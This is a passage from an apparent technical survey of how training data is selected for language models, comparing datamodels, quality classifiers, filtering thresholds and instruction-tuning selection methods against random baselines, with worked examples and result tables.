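A one-parameter example shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the data points are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ. The best θ is the mean, 5, and H is 3. The gradient at 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the estimate for θ without that point is 5 − 4/3 = 3.67, while the true value is 3. The estimate is too high because H still includes the curvature of the removed point. With the correct curvature of 2, the step gives exactly 3. With a thousand points, the difference would hardly matter.

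Language models fit these assumptions badly. Their loss surface isn't bowl-shaped, and for a model with 125 million parameters, H would have 125 million rows and as many columns. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) avoid these problems with an estimator called TRAK, which replaces the trained model with a linear approximation near its final parameters, compresses each example's gradient to 16,384 numbers by random projection, and computes influence scores for that simpler problem. They averaged over four models because separate training runs on the same data end with different parameters.

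Datamodels extend the idea from single removals to whole training sets. The linear version predicts the loss on x by adding up one number per example:

predicted loss(S) = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

where b is a constant and the weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. Researchers can find the weights by training models on thousands of random subsets, recording each model's loss and fitting a linear regression. Engstrom and colleagues instead used TRAK to estimate them, which takes only a few models.

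Suppose the loss on the target is 3.00 without examples A, B and C, their weights are −0.30, −0.25 and −0.10, and there is room for two of them. The predicted loss is 2.45 with A and B, 2.60 with A and C, and 2.65 with B and C, so A and B are the best pair. Sorting the examples by weight and taking the two lowest gives the same answer without comparing pairs. This shortcut makes the method usable on a web crawl, which has far too many possible subsets to compare.

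The shortcut assumes that each example has a fixed effect, whatever else is in the set. Suppose A and B are nearly the same document, so that once A is in, B lowers the loss by only another 0.02. The real loss with A and B is then 2.68, and A and C would have been the better choice. Leave-one-out scores have a different problem. If the full set contains both A and B, removing either one changes the loss very little, so both look worthless, although removing both would raise the loss much more. These numbers illustrate Xie's objection to scoring examples individually. Only experiments can show whether it matters for real web text.

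### What datamodels chose from a web crawl

Engstrom and colleagues cut the English part of C4, a cleaned web crawl, into about 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens. They chose four target tasks: LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), SQuAD (answering questions about a Wikipedia excerpt), Jeopardy (trivia from the quiz show) and CS-Algorithms (small puzzles, such as checking whether brackets match). They used some of each task's questions to select data and kept the rest for testing. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each selection for the same number of tokens, repeating smaller selections more often. The main text gives the number of training tokens as 6 billion and an appendix gives it as 26 billion, but only the larger figure fits the compute comparison below.

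They compared datamodel selection with two established methods. Classifier, which developers had used for GPT-3 and PaLM, trains a small model to tell target text from ordinary web text and favours pages that resemble the target. DSIR (data selection with importance resampling) samples pages so that their counts of words and short phrases match the target's. Both methods use only the text itself, not how a model learns from it. As a baseline, they trained ten models on randomly selected text to show how much the results varied.

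Datamodel selection raised the probability of the correct answer on all four tasks. The small models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. The classifier and DSIR did about as well as datamodels on LAMBADA but did not consistently beat random selection on the other tasks, even though they selected text to match the test tasks. Engstrom and colleagues also trained a model on the text with the worst datamodel scores for SQuAD, and it did much worse than a model trained on random text. The scores therefore identified both good and bad training text, which the reward model in the best-of-five experiment did not clearly do.

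Some of the chosen text looks useless. One top-scoring piece for Jeopardy repeats the phrase "ireland's national flower photo" over and over, and another lists actresses' names mixed with stray words. The top pieces for the bracket puzzles include an advertisement for riding lessons that runs into discount offers. The top pieces for SQuAD include a sofa advertisement with a question addressed to the reader, while the lowest-scoring pieces include an interview about machine learning and numbered lines from Shakespeare's *Richard II*. A human rater or an AI judge would presumably reverse much of this order.

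The flower-photo page's high score doesn't establish that it is good training data. The published samples are 500-character excerpts from longer pieces, and they come from the top 0.01% of the scores. With 217 million noisy estimates, some pieces will reach the top by luck. The experiment shows that the selection as a whole was useful, but no one retrained a model without that page to measure its contribution.

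A second experiment asked whether the method could improve a model's general skills. Engstrom and colleagues chose data for LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy together, using the 125-million-parameter models to compute the scores, and then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the selection. Classifier and DSIR now aimed at their usual target, a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. On 15 benchmarks, the average accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter models works out as follows:

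| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| datamodel selection | 38.3 |
| semantic deduplication | 36.4 |
| random | 36.3 |
| Classifier | 35.6 |
| DSIR | 35.2 |
| random, with twice the compute | 38.3 |

Datamodel selection thus helped as much as doubling the compute, while selecting text that resembled clean sources either didn't help or did slight harm. When Engstrom and colleagues gave Classifier and DSIR the same three target tasks as the datamodels, neither beat random selection, so the choice of target can't explain the whole difference.

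The net gain came entirely from six of the 15 benchmarks, which test reading comprehension or world knowledge. Engstrom and colleagues had used datamodels to choose training data that would improve these skills, with targets that included SQuAD and Jeopardy. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%. Across the other nine benchmarks, the model did very slightly worse than the random baseline.

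The twofold gain also excludes the compute used to produce the scores. Training the four reference models took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, more than the 2.0 × 10²⁰ for the 1.3-billion-parameter model that benefited, and computing gradients for the whole pool took more than twice as much again. A developer who wanted only that one model would have done better to use the compute to train a bigger one. Engstrom and colleagues answer that developers can reuse the scores and that real models are far larger, so scoring would take relatively little compute. This is reasonable if scores from a tiny model still pick good text for a very large one, but their tests stop at 1.3 billion parameters. They also suggest using datamodels to select for fairness or alignment with human preferences, but did not try it.

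### What the classifier has learned to recognise

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a competition for filtering web text. Every entrant starts from the same crawl and trains with the same recipe, so differences in the results should come from the data. The main measure, Core, is the average score on 22 tests, each rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

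The first experiment compared types of filter, using models of 1.4 billion parameters. Text that had passed only basic cleaning rules scored 27.5. Keeping the pages that other pages were most likely to link to lowered the score to 26.1, while asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. A fastText classifier, which looks at words and word pairs, scored highest at 30.2, although it was one of the simplest filters. Rating pages could therefore clearly help, but the more elaborate ratings helped less than this simple one.

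Engstrom and colleagues also used fastText features, so the type of classifier probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. A fastText filter is trained on two sets of text, one labelled good and the other drawn from the ordinary web. Earlier developers used Wikipedia, books and similar prose as the good examples. Li and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, together with popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), this set is mostly instructions and questions with answers, with little encyclopedic prose. The classifier therefore favours web pages that read like explanations.

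Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, later also varied the target, using a different selection method. They converted pages and reference texts into vectors, ranked the pages by similarity to each reference text, and gave each page its best rank across all the reference texts. They then trained a fastText classifier to predict which pages would land in the top 10%. Both studies kept the top 10% of pages and trained models of about 7 billion parameters, but they used different tests, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a column.

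| Text treated as good | Li and colleagues | Mizrahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| none (no classifier) | 36.9 | 56.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 55.9 |
| pages linked from Reddit (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 | |
| Wikipedia, linked pages and books | 37.5 | |
| GitHub code | | 52.3 |
| arXiv papers | | 52.6 |
| StackExchange questions and answers | | 56.3 |
| school mathematics questions | | 60.4 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 60.2 |

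Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia gave no benefit in either column, which agrees with Engstrom and colleagues. The 36.9 comes from a public dataset that had gone through similar cleaning, so the comparison is close but not exact. Selecting text that resembled instructions and explanations added about four points in both columns. The choice of text for the good pile affected the results more than almost anything else Li and colleagues varied about the classifier. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text.

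Instructions may make such a good target because the tests consist largely of questions, so the filter selects text that resembles the tests. The mathematics result fits this explanation, since that collection also consists of questions with answers. But StackExchange has the same format and gave almost no gain, so the format alone is not enough. Perhaps StackExchange's subjects, which lean towards programming, are too far from the tests.

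Mizrahi and colleagues then made the matching explicit by using practice questions from the benchmarks as the good text. In a longer training run, this raised the average on ten standard tests to 66.5, compared with 64.8 for the filter from *DataComp-LM* and 63.3 for no filter. But on 39 other tests, their model scored 44.2, while the model trained on data from the *DataComp-LM* filter scored 46.3. Li and colleagues had chosen their good text by trying candidates and keeping the one with the best benchmark results, so their "quality" score was also tuned to benchmarks.

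The results also showed little sign of a common core of good pages. A filter aimed at the 39 other tests and the *DataComp-LM* filter produced models of nearly equal skill, yet only 32% of the pages they selected were the same. Two filters whose selections overlapped by 47% produced models with different strengths.

More accurate classifiers didn't produce better models either. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced fastText with a language model of 302 million parameters, accuracy at predicting the top pages rose from 75.4% to 82.4%, but the trained model's score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A classifier trained to separate benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time, but the model trained with it scored only 59.7. They suspect this task is too easy for the classifier to learn anything useful about which pages to keep. Reward models showed the same weak link between a rater's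 accuracy and the quality of the resulting model.

This last classifier is similar to the one that failed in Engstrom and colleagues' study, yet here it still beat unfiltered text by more than three points. Engstrom and colleagues used much smaller models and a different web crawl. They also added randomness to Classifier's cut-off to keep the selection diverse, which let in some lower-scoring pages. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but none of the experiments tests them separately.

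The FineWeb-Edu classifier described earlier selects for educational value instead. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained it on grades that Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave to 460,000 random pages. Filtering by the classifier's score improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, especially MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), ARC (school science) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). On MMLU, training on the filtered text matched the final result of another public dataset, Matrix, with almost ten times fewer tokens. These tests all resemble schoolwork, so filtering for school-like text should improve results on them. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens each from FineWeb-Edu and their own dataset. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave a Core score of 41.9, compared with 48.9 for their dataset.

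The approach carries over to at least one other language. *From Data to Device* (2026), an account of a German-first model with 2.7 billion parameters, reports that training on the German text its filters had rejected produced the worst model. It also reports that simple cleaning rules brought a considerable gain, and that prioritizing text with higher educational scores improved results further.

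Part of the explanation may lie in what such classifiers remove. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, start from the score that an ideal classifier would give:

score(page) = p_good / (p_good + p_web)

Here p_good is that kind of page's share of the good pile, and p_web is its share of the web. A kind of page that makes up 2% of both scores 0.5. One that makes up 1% of the good pile but only 0.1% of the web scores 0.91. The second kind scores higher despite being less common in the good pile, because it is much rarer on the web. This type of classifier therefore favors pages that differ from typical web text as much as it favors pages that resemble the good text.

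The tests used models of 350 million parameters and several good piles. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on school science questions, but it did not reliably make the models better at predicting the good pile itself. For two of the piles, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the pile worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. A method that did match the web sample to one of these piles, a set of synthetic answers called OpenOrca, predicted the pile better but did worse on the science questions. DSIR is also a matching method, so this may help explain why it did poorly against random selection.

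They report that filtered web text can train a better model than the good text itself, with 53.8% accuracy against 50.1%. However, OpenOrca was too small to pretrain on, so the "good text" in this comparison was the top 20% of the crawl as ranked by an OpenOrca classifier. The filtered text was the top 1% as ranked by a second classifier, which was trained to recognise that 20%. The result therefore shows that a second, much stricter round of filtering helped, but not whether filtered text would beat an unlimited supply of genuinely curated text.

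In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text in a training set with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources. This raised the Core score by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the web text was poorly filtered, but lowered it by 1.2 points when they used their own filtered text. At least on these tests, sources that look better to readers can therefore be worse to train on than well-filtered web text.

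### How much text to discard

Once pages have scores, someone has to choose a cut-off. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion source tokens with a minimum score of 3, and 5.4 trillion with a minimum of 2. Li and colleagues found that keeping the top 10% of pages gave a Core score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. These results favour strict filtering, but they come from one size of model and one length of training.

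Research on pruning (discarding part of a dataset before training) had already suggested that no fixed rule for choosing examples would work in every case. Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers should keep hard examples when data are plentiful and easy ones when data are scarce. The intuition is that a model with plenty of data has already learned what it can from the easy examples, while a model with little data first needs to learn the basic pattern.

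This advice is difficult to apply to a web crawl. Marion and colleagues studied perplexity as a pruning score in 2023, and in *DataComp-LM*, keeping the pages with low perplexity raised the Core score from 27.5 to 29.0. The pool was enormous, so Sorscher and colleagues' advice would have been to keep the high-perplexity pages instead. High perplexity can mean that the text is garbled, as it can with answers, which probably explains the mismatch.

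Goyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best cut-off also depends on compute. They studied models that learn from images and captions. According to Mizrahi and colleagues' summary of the result, larger models did better with looser filters when data were limited. In that setting, a strict filter leaves so few examples that the model has to train on them repeatedly.

Mizrahi and colleagues found the same pattern in language models that never saw a page twice. They kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the text and trained models over a thousandfold range of compute. The top 3% was best for small budgets and the top 10% for larger ones. They fitted the rule

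best percentage to keep ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Sixteen times as much compute doubles the share worth keeping. At 10²⁰ operations the formula gives 4%, and at 10²³ it gives about 22%. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest models behind the fit used less than a tenth of that compute. The rule also assumes that model size and training length grow together. When Mizrahi and colleagues trained a model of fixed size for longer, the best cut-off loosened much more slowly.

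Since no page was repeated, repetition can't be the whole reason that large models do better with looser filters. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from noisier text and benefit more from its variety. In practice, the need to avoid repetition would also favor looser filters, because strict ones leave too little text. The top 10% of one of their crawls amounts to 630 billion tokens, while developers now train on 15 trillion or more.

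That crawl, Nemotron-CC, is also the closest these studies come to filtering synthetic pretraining text, because a model wrote 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens by rephrasing web pages. Filters helped there too, raising the average on the ten standard tests in the longer run from 64.9 with no filter to 65.9 with the *DataComp-LM* method and 67.5 with benchmark matching.

This complicates the usual practice of testing filters on small models. The ranking of datasets seems to transfer well to larger models. Across ten curation methods, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between scores at 400 million and 7 billion parameters, and of 0.98 between 3 billion and 7 billion. The best cut-off transfers less well, so a developer can use a small experiment to identify a good classifier and still throw away too much text.

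### How reliable attribution scores are

In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, datamodels did better than text similarity. This may be a reason for developers to replace quality ratings with attribution scores. The most direct way to test the scores would be to remove examples, retrain the model and see whether the scores predicted the change, but even an approximate version of this test takes hundreds of training runs. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark that judges attribution methods by how well they work on practical tasks.

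Jiao and colleagues compared methods for choosing pretraining text. They took a model of 1 billion parameters at two checkpoints, 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and trained it from each for 200 more steps on text that each method had selected from FineWeb, with LAMBADA as the target. They then averaged the model's accuracy on seven tests.

| Selection method | Accuracy from 10,000 steps (%) | Accuracy from 30,000 steps (%) | Relative cost |
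|---|---|---|---|
| random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| word overlap with the target (BM25) | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| learned estimate of influence (MATES) | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

Every method beat random selection, but gradient similarity took eleven times as much compute as counting shared words and did no better. The educational classifier, which uses no information about the model or the target, ranked a close second when training started from the first checkpoint and ranked first when it started from the second.

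The methods' ranking is uncertain because the margins are small. From the first checkpoint, the table's four text-selection methods differ by less than 0.3 points. In the noise measurements described earlier, models of similar size pretrained from different random seeds varied by about 0.4 points, although runs that continue from a shared checkpoint probably vary less. Jiao and colleagues also added some randomness to each method's selection to keep it diverse, and reported results with the amount that worked best. With a poor setting, a method could do worse than random selection. The random baseline had no setting to tune, so some of the advantage over it may come from the tuning.

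These results don't refute the earlier success of datamodels, because *DATE-LM* did not test Engstrom and colleagues' method, and 200 steps of extra training is a much weaker test than training from scratch. But they show that a gradient-based score isn't automatically better than a rating that takes less compute. In a fine-tuning version of the test, gradient methods again did no better on average than random selection.

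The second task is tracing a fact back to the training examples a model learned it from. In earlier tests, the right examples tended to share words with the model's answer, so a word search could find them. Jiao and colleagues removed this shortcut by training models on altered facts, for example with Google in place of Microsoft. They measured what share of the supporting examples appeared among a method's 50 top-ranked examples.

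With Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, word search found 31% and the best gradient method found 50%. With Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, the best gradient method found 62.6%, and comparing the model's internal representations of the texts found 62.5%. One gradient method, which multiplies raw gradients without adjusting for their length, fell from 47% on Pythia to 23% on Llama. The advantage of attribution therefore depended on both the model and the formula, and the methods that were good at finding facts did not choose the best pretraining text.

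## Instruction tuning: a few highly rated examples against a random sample

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers. It needs far less data than pretraining. In 2023, several research groups reported that about a thousand well-chosen examples could work as well as tens of thousands, and many papers on how to choose such examples followed.

Most of this work compared the chosen examples with the full dataset they came from. Later studies compared them with a random sample of the same size, and much of the advantage disappeared, especially when the pool held millions of examples. Selection helped when researchers picked examples that resembled particular tasks. Nearly all the outcomes measured were skills or an AI judge's preferences, and only a few concerned honesty.

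### The case for small datasets

LIMA (2023) collected 1,000 instruction-answer pairs, some written by hand and others taken from community forums, chosen for quality and variety. It argued that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to teach it the style of a good answer. If so, a few good examples should be enough.

People chose LIMA's examples, whereas AlpaGasus (2023) used GPT-3.5 to score the 52,000 synthetic examples in the Alpaca dataset from 1 to 5 and kept about 9,000 of the highest-scoring ones. Deita (2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite examples to make them more complex or better and to score the results, then trained a cheaper model to do the scoring. Deita also compares each candidate with the examples already chosen and skips near-repeats, so its selection depends partly on what else is in the set.

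LIMA still compares well with some much larger datasets. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 32.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on all 52,000 Alpaca examples cut the rate to 10.8% and made its answers about a quarter as long. But the two datasets have different instructions and different authors, so we can't conclude from this comparison whether ratings could be used to find the best examples within one pool.

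Ratings have to be tested against a random baseline, because comparing a chosen subset with the full dataset doesn't show whether the ratings helped. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found that models trained on either random or selected subsets often beat the model trained on the full dataset. They had not tuned the training settings for the full datasets, which may explain part of this. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite for Alpaca, where random subsets of 1 to 15% always did worse than the full set.

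### Ratings against random samples

Shen (2024) tested AlpaGasus-style ratings in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. He fine-tuned one Llama-2-7B model on the examples ChatGPT had rated highest and another on random examples, then had GPT-4 compare their answers. His winning score is 1 plus the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, so a score of 1 is a tie.

| Pool | Examples selected | Highest-rated against random | Longest answers against random |
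|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Alpaca | 9,000 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| WizardLM | 4,200 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Dolly | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Dolly | 3,000 | 1.16 | 1.25 |

The ratings helped modestly in four of the five comparisons, and picking the longest answers helped more every time. Without repeated random draws, we can't tell how much of the smaller gains is luck.

Diddee and Ippolito ran a broader test later in 2024. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples selected from four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. They compared four selection methods (AlpaGasus, Deita, choosing the longest answers, and a difficulty score called IFD) with three random draws. Only Deita consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the number of selected examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000. On the Dolly dataset, IFD was the best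 method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000.

The best method also depended on the benchmark. Results on AlpacaEval barely correlated with results on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify. At the largest budget, the correlation was close to negative. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can pick the answer that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on any subset, selected or random.

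The ratings did contain some information. Diddee and Ippolito drew extra random samples after removing every example that any of the four methods had put in its top 10,000. In most evaluations, models trained on these samples did worse than all the other models. This resembles the result for the best and worst of five answers, where the ratings were more reliable for identifying harmful examples than especially helpful ones.

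Rating also costs money. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that selecting examples from Alpaca costs $13 with AlpaGasus, $34 with Deita and $111 with IFD, while fine-tuning on the whole dataset costs $16. At these prices, AlpaGasus saves at most about $3, and Deita and IFD cost more than they save unless someone reuses the ratings.

The pools in these tests were small by the standards of current developers. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, from October 2024, used two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5 (more than a million examples) and the English part of WildChat (over 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT). Six methods each selected 10,000 examples from each pool to train Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The models were scored on their average across benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The baseline was five random draws from each pool.

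No method did significantly better than random selection, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. But the significance test was weak because it pooled scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty. The same model might get 35% on one and 80% on another, so a real gain of a point or two would have been very hard to detect.

Comparing each average with the five random draws is more informative. Two pools, two models and six methods give 24 results. Five beat all the random draws, ten fell below all of them, and nine landed in between. If a method were equivalent to random selection, its average would have a one-in-six chance of ranking first among itself and the five draws, and the same chance of ranking last, so we would expect about four of each. The methods ranked first about as often as expected by chance, but last more than twice as often.

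The failures came mainly from the four methods that score each example separately: IFD, cross-entropy (the student's loss on the example), SelectIT (the model itself rates examples from 1 to 5) and LESS (a gradient-based influence score). Of their 16 results, one beat every random draw and nine lost to every draw. The other two methods, DiverseEvol and ZIP, select for variety across the set. Of their eight results, four beat every random draw and one lost to every draw.

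Training on the entire pool also beat the average small random sample in all four settings, by about four points for Llama on OpenHermes. The experiment left out AlpaGasus and Deita because having a strong external model score a million examples would have cost too much. The negative result is therefore best supported for scores that the student model computes itself.

### Choosing examples for particular tasks

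Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested how selection methods perform as the pool of candidate examples grows. They collected the 5.8 million examples from which developers had built TÜLU 2, an open instruction-tuning dataset, and drew a smaller pool of 200,000 from them. They used nine methods to select 10,000 examples from each pool, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection. Two of the methods were random baselines, one sampling uniformly from the pool and the other sampling equally from each source.

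Seven evaluations measured the results: MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (reasoning), TydiQA (questions in several languages), HumanEval (coding), SQuAD (reading) and AlpacaEval (chat answers graded by an AI judge). The last three columns of the table are for the large pool.

| Method | Average, 200,000 pool | Average, 5.8 million pool | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
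| random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 16.5 | 78.0 | 29.0 |
| random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 17.4 | 83.6 | 15.1 |
| highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 6.1 | 74.4 | 2.5 |
| middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 12.5 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 13.0 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | | | |
| text similarity (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 23.1 | 88.8 | 10.9 |
| text similarity (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 29.9 | 88.3 | 43.8 |
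| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 88.5 | 53.5 |

IFD stands for instruction-following difficulty. For a question Q and an answer A, it is

IFD = loss(A given Q) / loss(A alone)

where each loss is the model's average loss per answer token. Suppose the loss on an answer is 2.0 without the question. If the question lowers it to 1.0, the IFD score is 0.5; if the question lowers it only to 1.9, the score is 0.95. The method keeps high scores, on the theory that the model has most to learn where the question helps it least. Unfortunately, an answer that has nothing to do with its question also scores close to 1. The score is sensitive to filler as well: *T-SHIRT* (2025) reports that more than 20% of answer tokens are uninformative and that leaving them out changes IFD scores considerably.

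Compared with balanced random selection from the large pool, selecting with IFD raised the AlpacaEval score from 29.0 to 44.6 but lowered the SQuAD score from 78.0 to 46.6. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples, AlpacaEval rose to 57.4 and SQuAD fell to 17.0. An unusually large share of the examples IFD selected came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. Training on these chats teaches a model to answer like ChatGPT, which helps on AlpacaEval.

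SQuAD answers are scored by their overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that gives the right answer in a long paragraph gets a low score. Some of the collapse may therefore be a change of style rather than a loss of reading ability. Style can't explain all of it, because the IFD model also did worse than balanced random selection on MMLU and GSM8K, where extra words should matter much less. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found a similar split, with IFD beating Deita on AlpacaEval 2 but losing to it on BBH.

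RDS+, a form of representation-based data similarity, starts from a few examples of the task that the model should do well. Ivison and colleagues used between 8 and 500 of these query examples for each evaluation and kept them separate from the test questions. They ran every query and every example in the pool through the model before fine-tuning. At each token i, the model's last layer produces a long list of numbers, h_i, called a hidden state. RDS+ combines the hidden states of a text with L tokens into one vector:

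v = Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count more because the model processes text from left to right, so later hidden states reflect more of the text. The method then measures the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between each query and each example in the pool. It takes the closest remaining example for each query in turn, repeating the cycle until the set is full.

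When Ivison and colleagues selected one dataset for all seven tasks, letting the tasks take turns choosing examples gave a final result of 50.9, while averaging similarity scores across tasks gave 47.9. Matches for GSM8K had higher similarity scores than matches for AlpacaEval, so averaging filled the dataset with mathematics. Reward scores pose the same problem across prompts, because some prompts get higher scores than others.

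Similarity to a task may have succeeded where IFD and perplexity failed because those two scores each rank the pool in a single order, putting the same examples first whether the model is being trained for arithmetic or chat. About 70% of this pool also came from one source, Open Orca, so a targeted method had plenty of room to find more relevant examples than a random sample would. *Train on Validation (ToV)* supports this explanation. When its pool and target came from the same dataset, its targeted selection still beat random selection, but only by a small margin.

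The size of the pool also matters. Ten thousand examples are 5% of the small pool but only 0.17% of the large one. The average for RDS+ rose by 4.1 points with the larger pool, which contains closer matches to the task. The average for IFD fell by 2.9 points. The larger pool also contains examples with more extreme IFD scores, and the most extreme ones are often strange.

Targeting didn't always work, however. NV-Embed also compared the pool with the task's examples but barely beat random selection. Nayak and colleagues recommend analysing how examples are represented separately from the rule for selecting them. NV-Embed and RDS+ used the same rule here, so the gap between their results must come from how they represent the examples.

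The 50.5 for RDS+ also overstates its advantage, because it is an average over seven models, each trained on data chosen for its own test. The data for IFD and random selection was not chosen this way. A fairer comparison trains one model per method on a single set of 326,000 examples. RDS+ then scored 50.9, balanced random selection 47.5, IFD 35.7 and the human-curated TÜLU 2 mixture 49.5. The advantage over random selection falls from 9.4 points to 3.4. RDS+ requires running the model on the entire pool, and Ivison and colleagues estimate that this extra computation is worthwhile only for sets of about 326,000 examples or more.

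When examples are selected by similarity, the results also depend on the choice of target. With queries from Arena-Hard, the benchmark of difficult chat requests, RDS+ scored 50.4 on the same seven evaluations, nearly as high as with the evaluations' own queries. But when Ivison and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and the newer TÜLU 3 pool, selection that favoured good chat answers damaged other skills, as it had with IFD. Arena-Hard queries gave the best AlpacaEval score (84.5), but the average was only 67.3, well below the 74.7 from balanced random selection, and the SQuAD score fell from 87.4 to 66.3.

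### Long answers

Choosing the longest answers requires no rating, and in Shen's experiments it worked better than choosing the answers ChatGPT rated highest, on every pool. Shen reasons, following LIMA, that if fine-tuning mostly teaches style, the best examples are those with the most useful style, and that detailed answers are usually more helpful. Another explanation, less favorable to the method, is that GPT-4, the judge, scores long answers higher.

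Shen checked this in two ways. He first read 50 comparisons that the model trained on long answers had won. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well, and he agreed with GPT-4 that the extra detail made the winner more helpful. In 4, he thought the longer answer was worse. He then told GPT-4 to ignore length, and its verdicts matched the earlier ones 94% of the time. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because GPT-4 may fail to follow the instruction if it is strongly biased toward long answers.

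Benchmarks scored without a judge are better evidence. On seven that test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers averaged 49.9%, compared with 48.1% for the highest-rated answers and 47.9% for random ones. So training on long answers probably improved more than the judge's ratings. One possible reason is that 1,000 long answers contain many more tokens to learn from than 1,000 ordinary ones. That may also be why Necula and colleagues got good results from answers that were long relative to their prompts. They point out that these examples come from tasks where the answer has to expand on the prompt, unlike multiple-choice questions, where it may be a single letter.

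The advantage is less dependable elsewhere. Diddee and Ippolito found that the longest answers did not consistently beat random ones on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, choosing long examples from each of many clusters beat all five random draws for Llama3-8B on both pools, but did no better than a typical random draw for Qwen2-7B. The paper suggests that weaker base models gain more from long texts.

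Length also complicates the RDS+ results, because Ivison and colleagues used the first version of AlpacaEval, which doesn't correct for it. Without AlpacaEval, the single RDS+ model trained on TÜLU 2 data still averages 51.8 on the other six evaluations, against 48.2 for balanced random selection, and most of that lead comes from school mathematics. With the TÜLU 3 pool, leaving out AlpacaEval shrinks the lead to half a point, 75.5 against 75.0. Ivison and colleagues report one training run for each selection method, so a difference of half a point could easily be noise.

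Judges can go wrong in ways other than length. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a small experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on high-scoring answers, which did not all have the same training effect. Ten clean answers raised the model's average score with a GPT judge from 8.06 to about 8.85. Ten high-scoring answers with deliberately injected biases raised it only to 8.26, and fifty of them only to 8.46.

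### Coverage and difficulty

Random selection has the advantage of keeping roughly the same mix of examples as the pool. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* tested whether this mattered by sorting OpenHermes into clusters and taking the highest-scoring examples from each. With cross-entropy scores, clustering raised Llama's average from 47.6 to 52.5 and Qwen's from 54.0 to 57.2. It helped much less with SelectIT, and with IFD it helped Llama but slightly hurt Qwen. Even the improved versions mostly scored below the average random draw.

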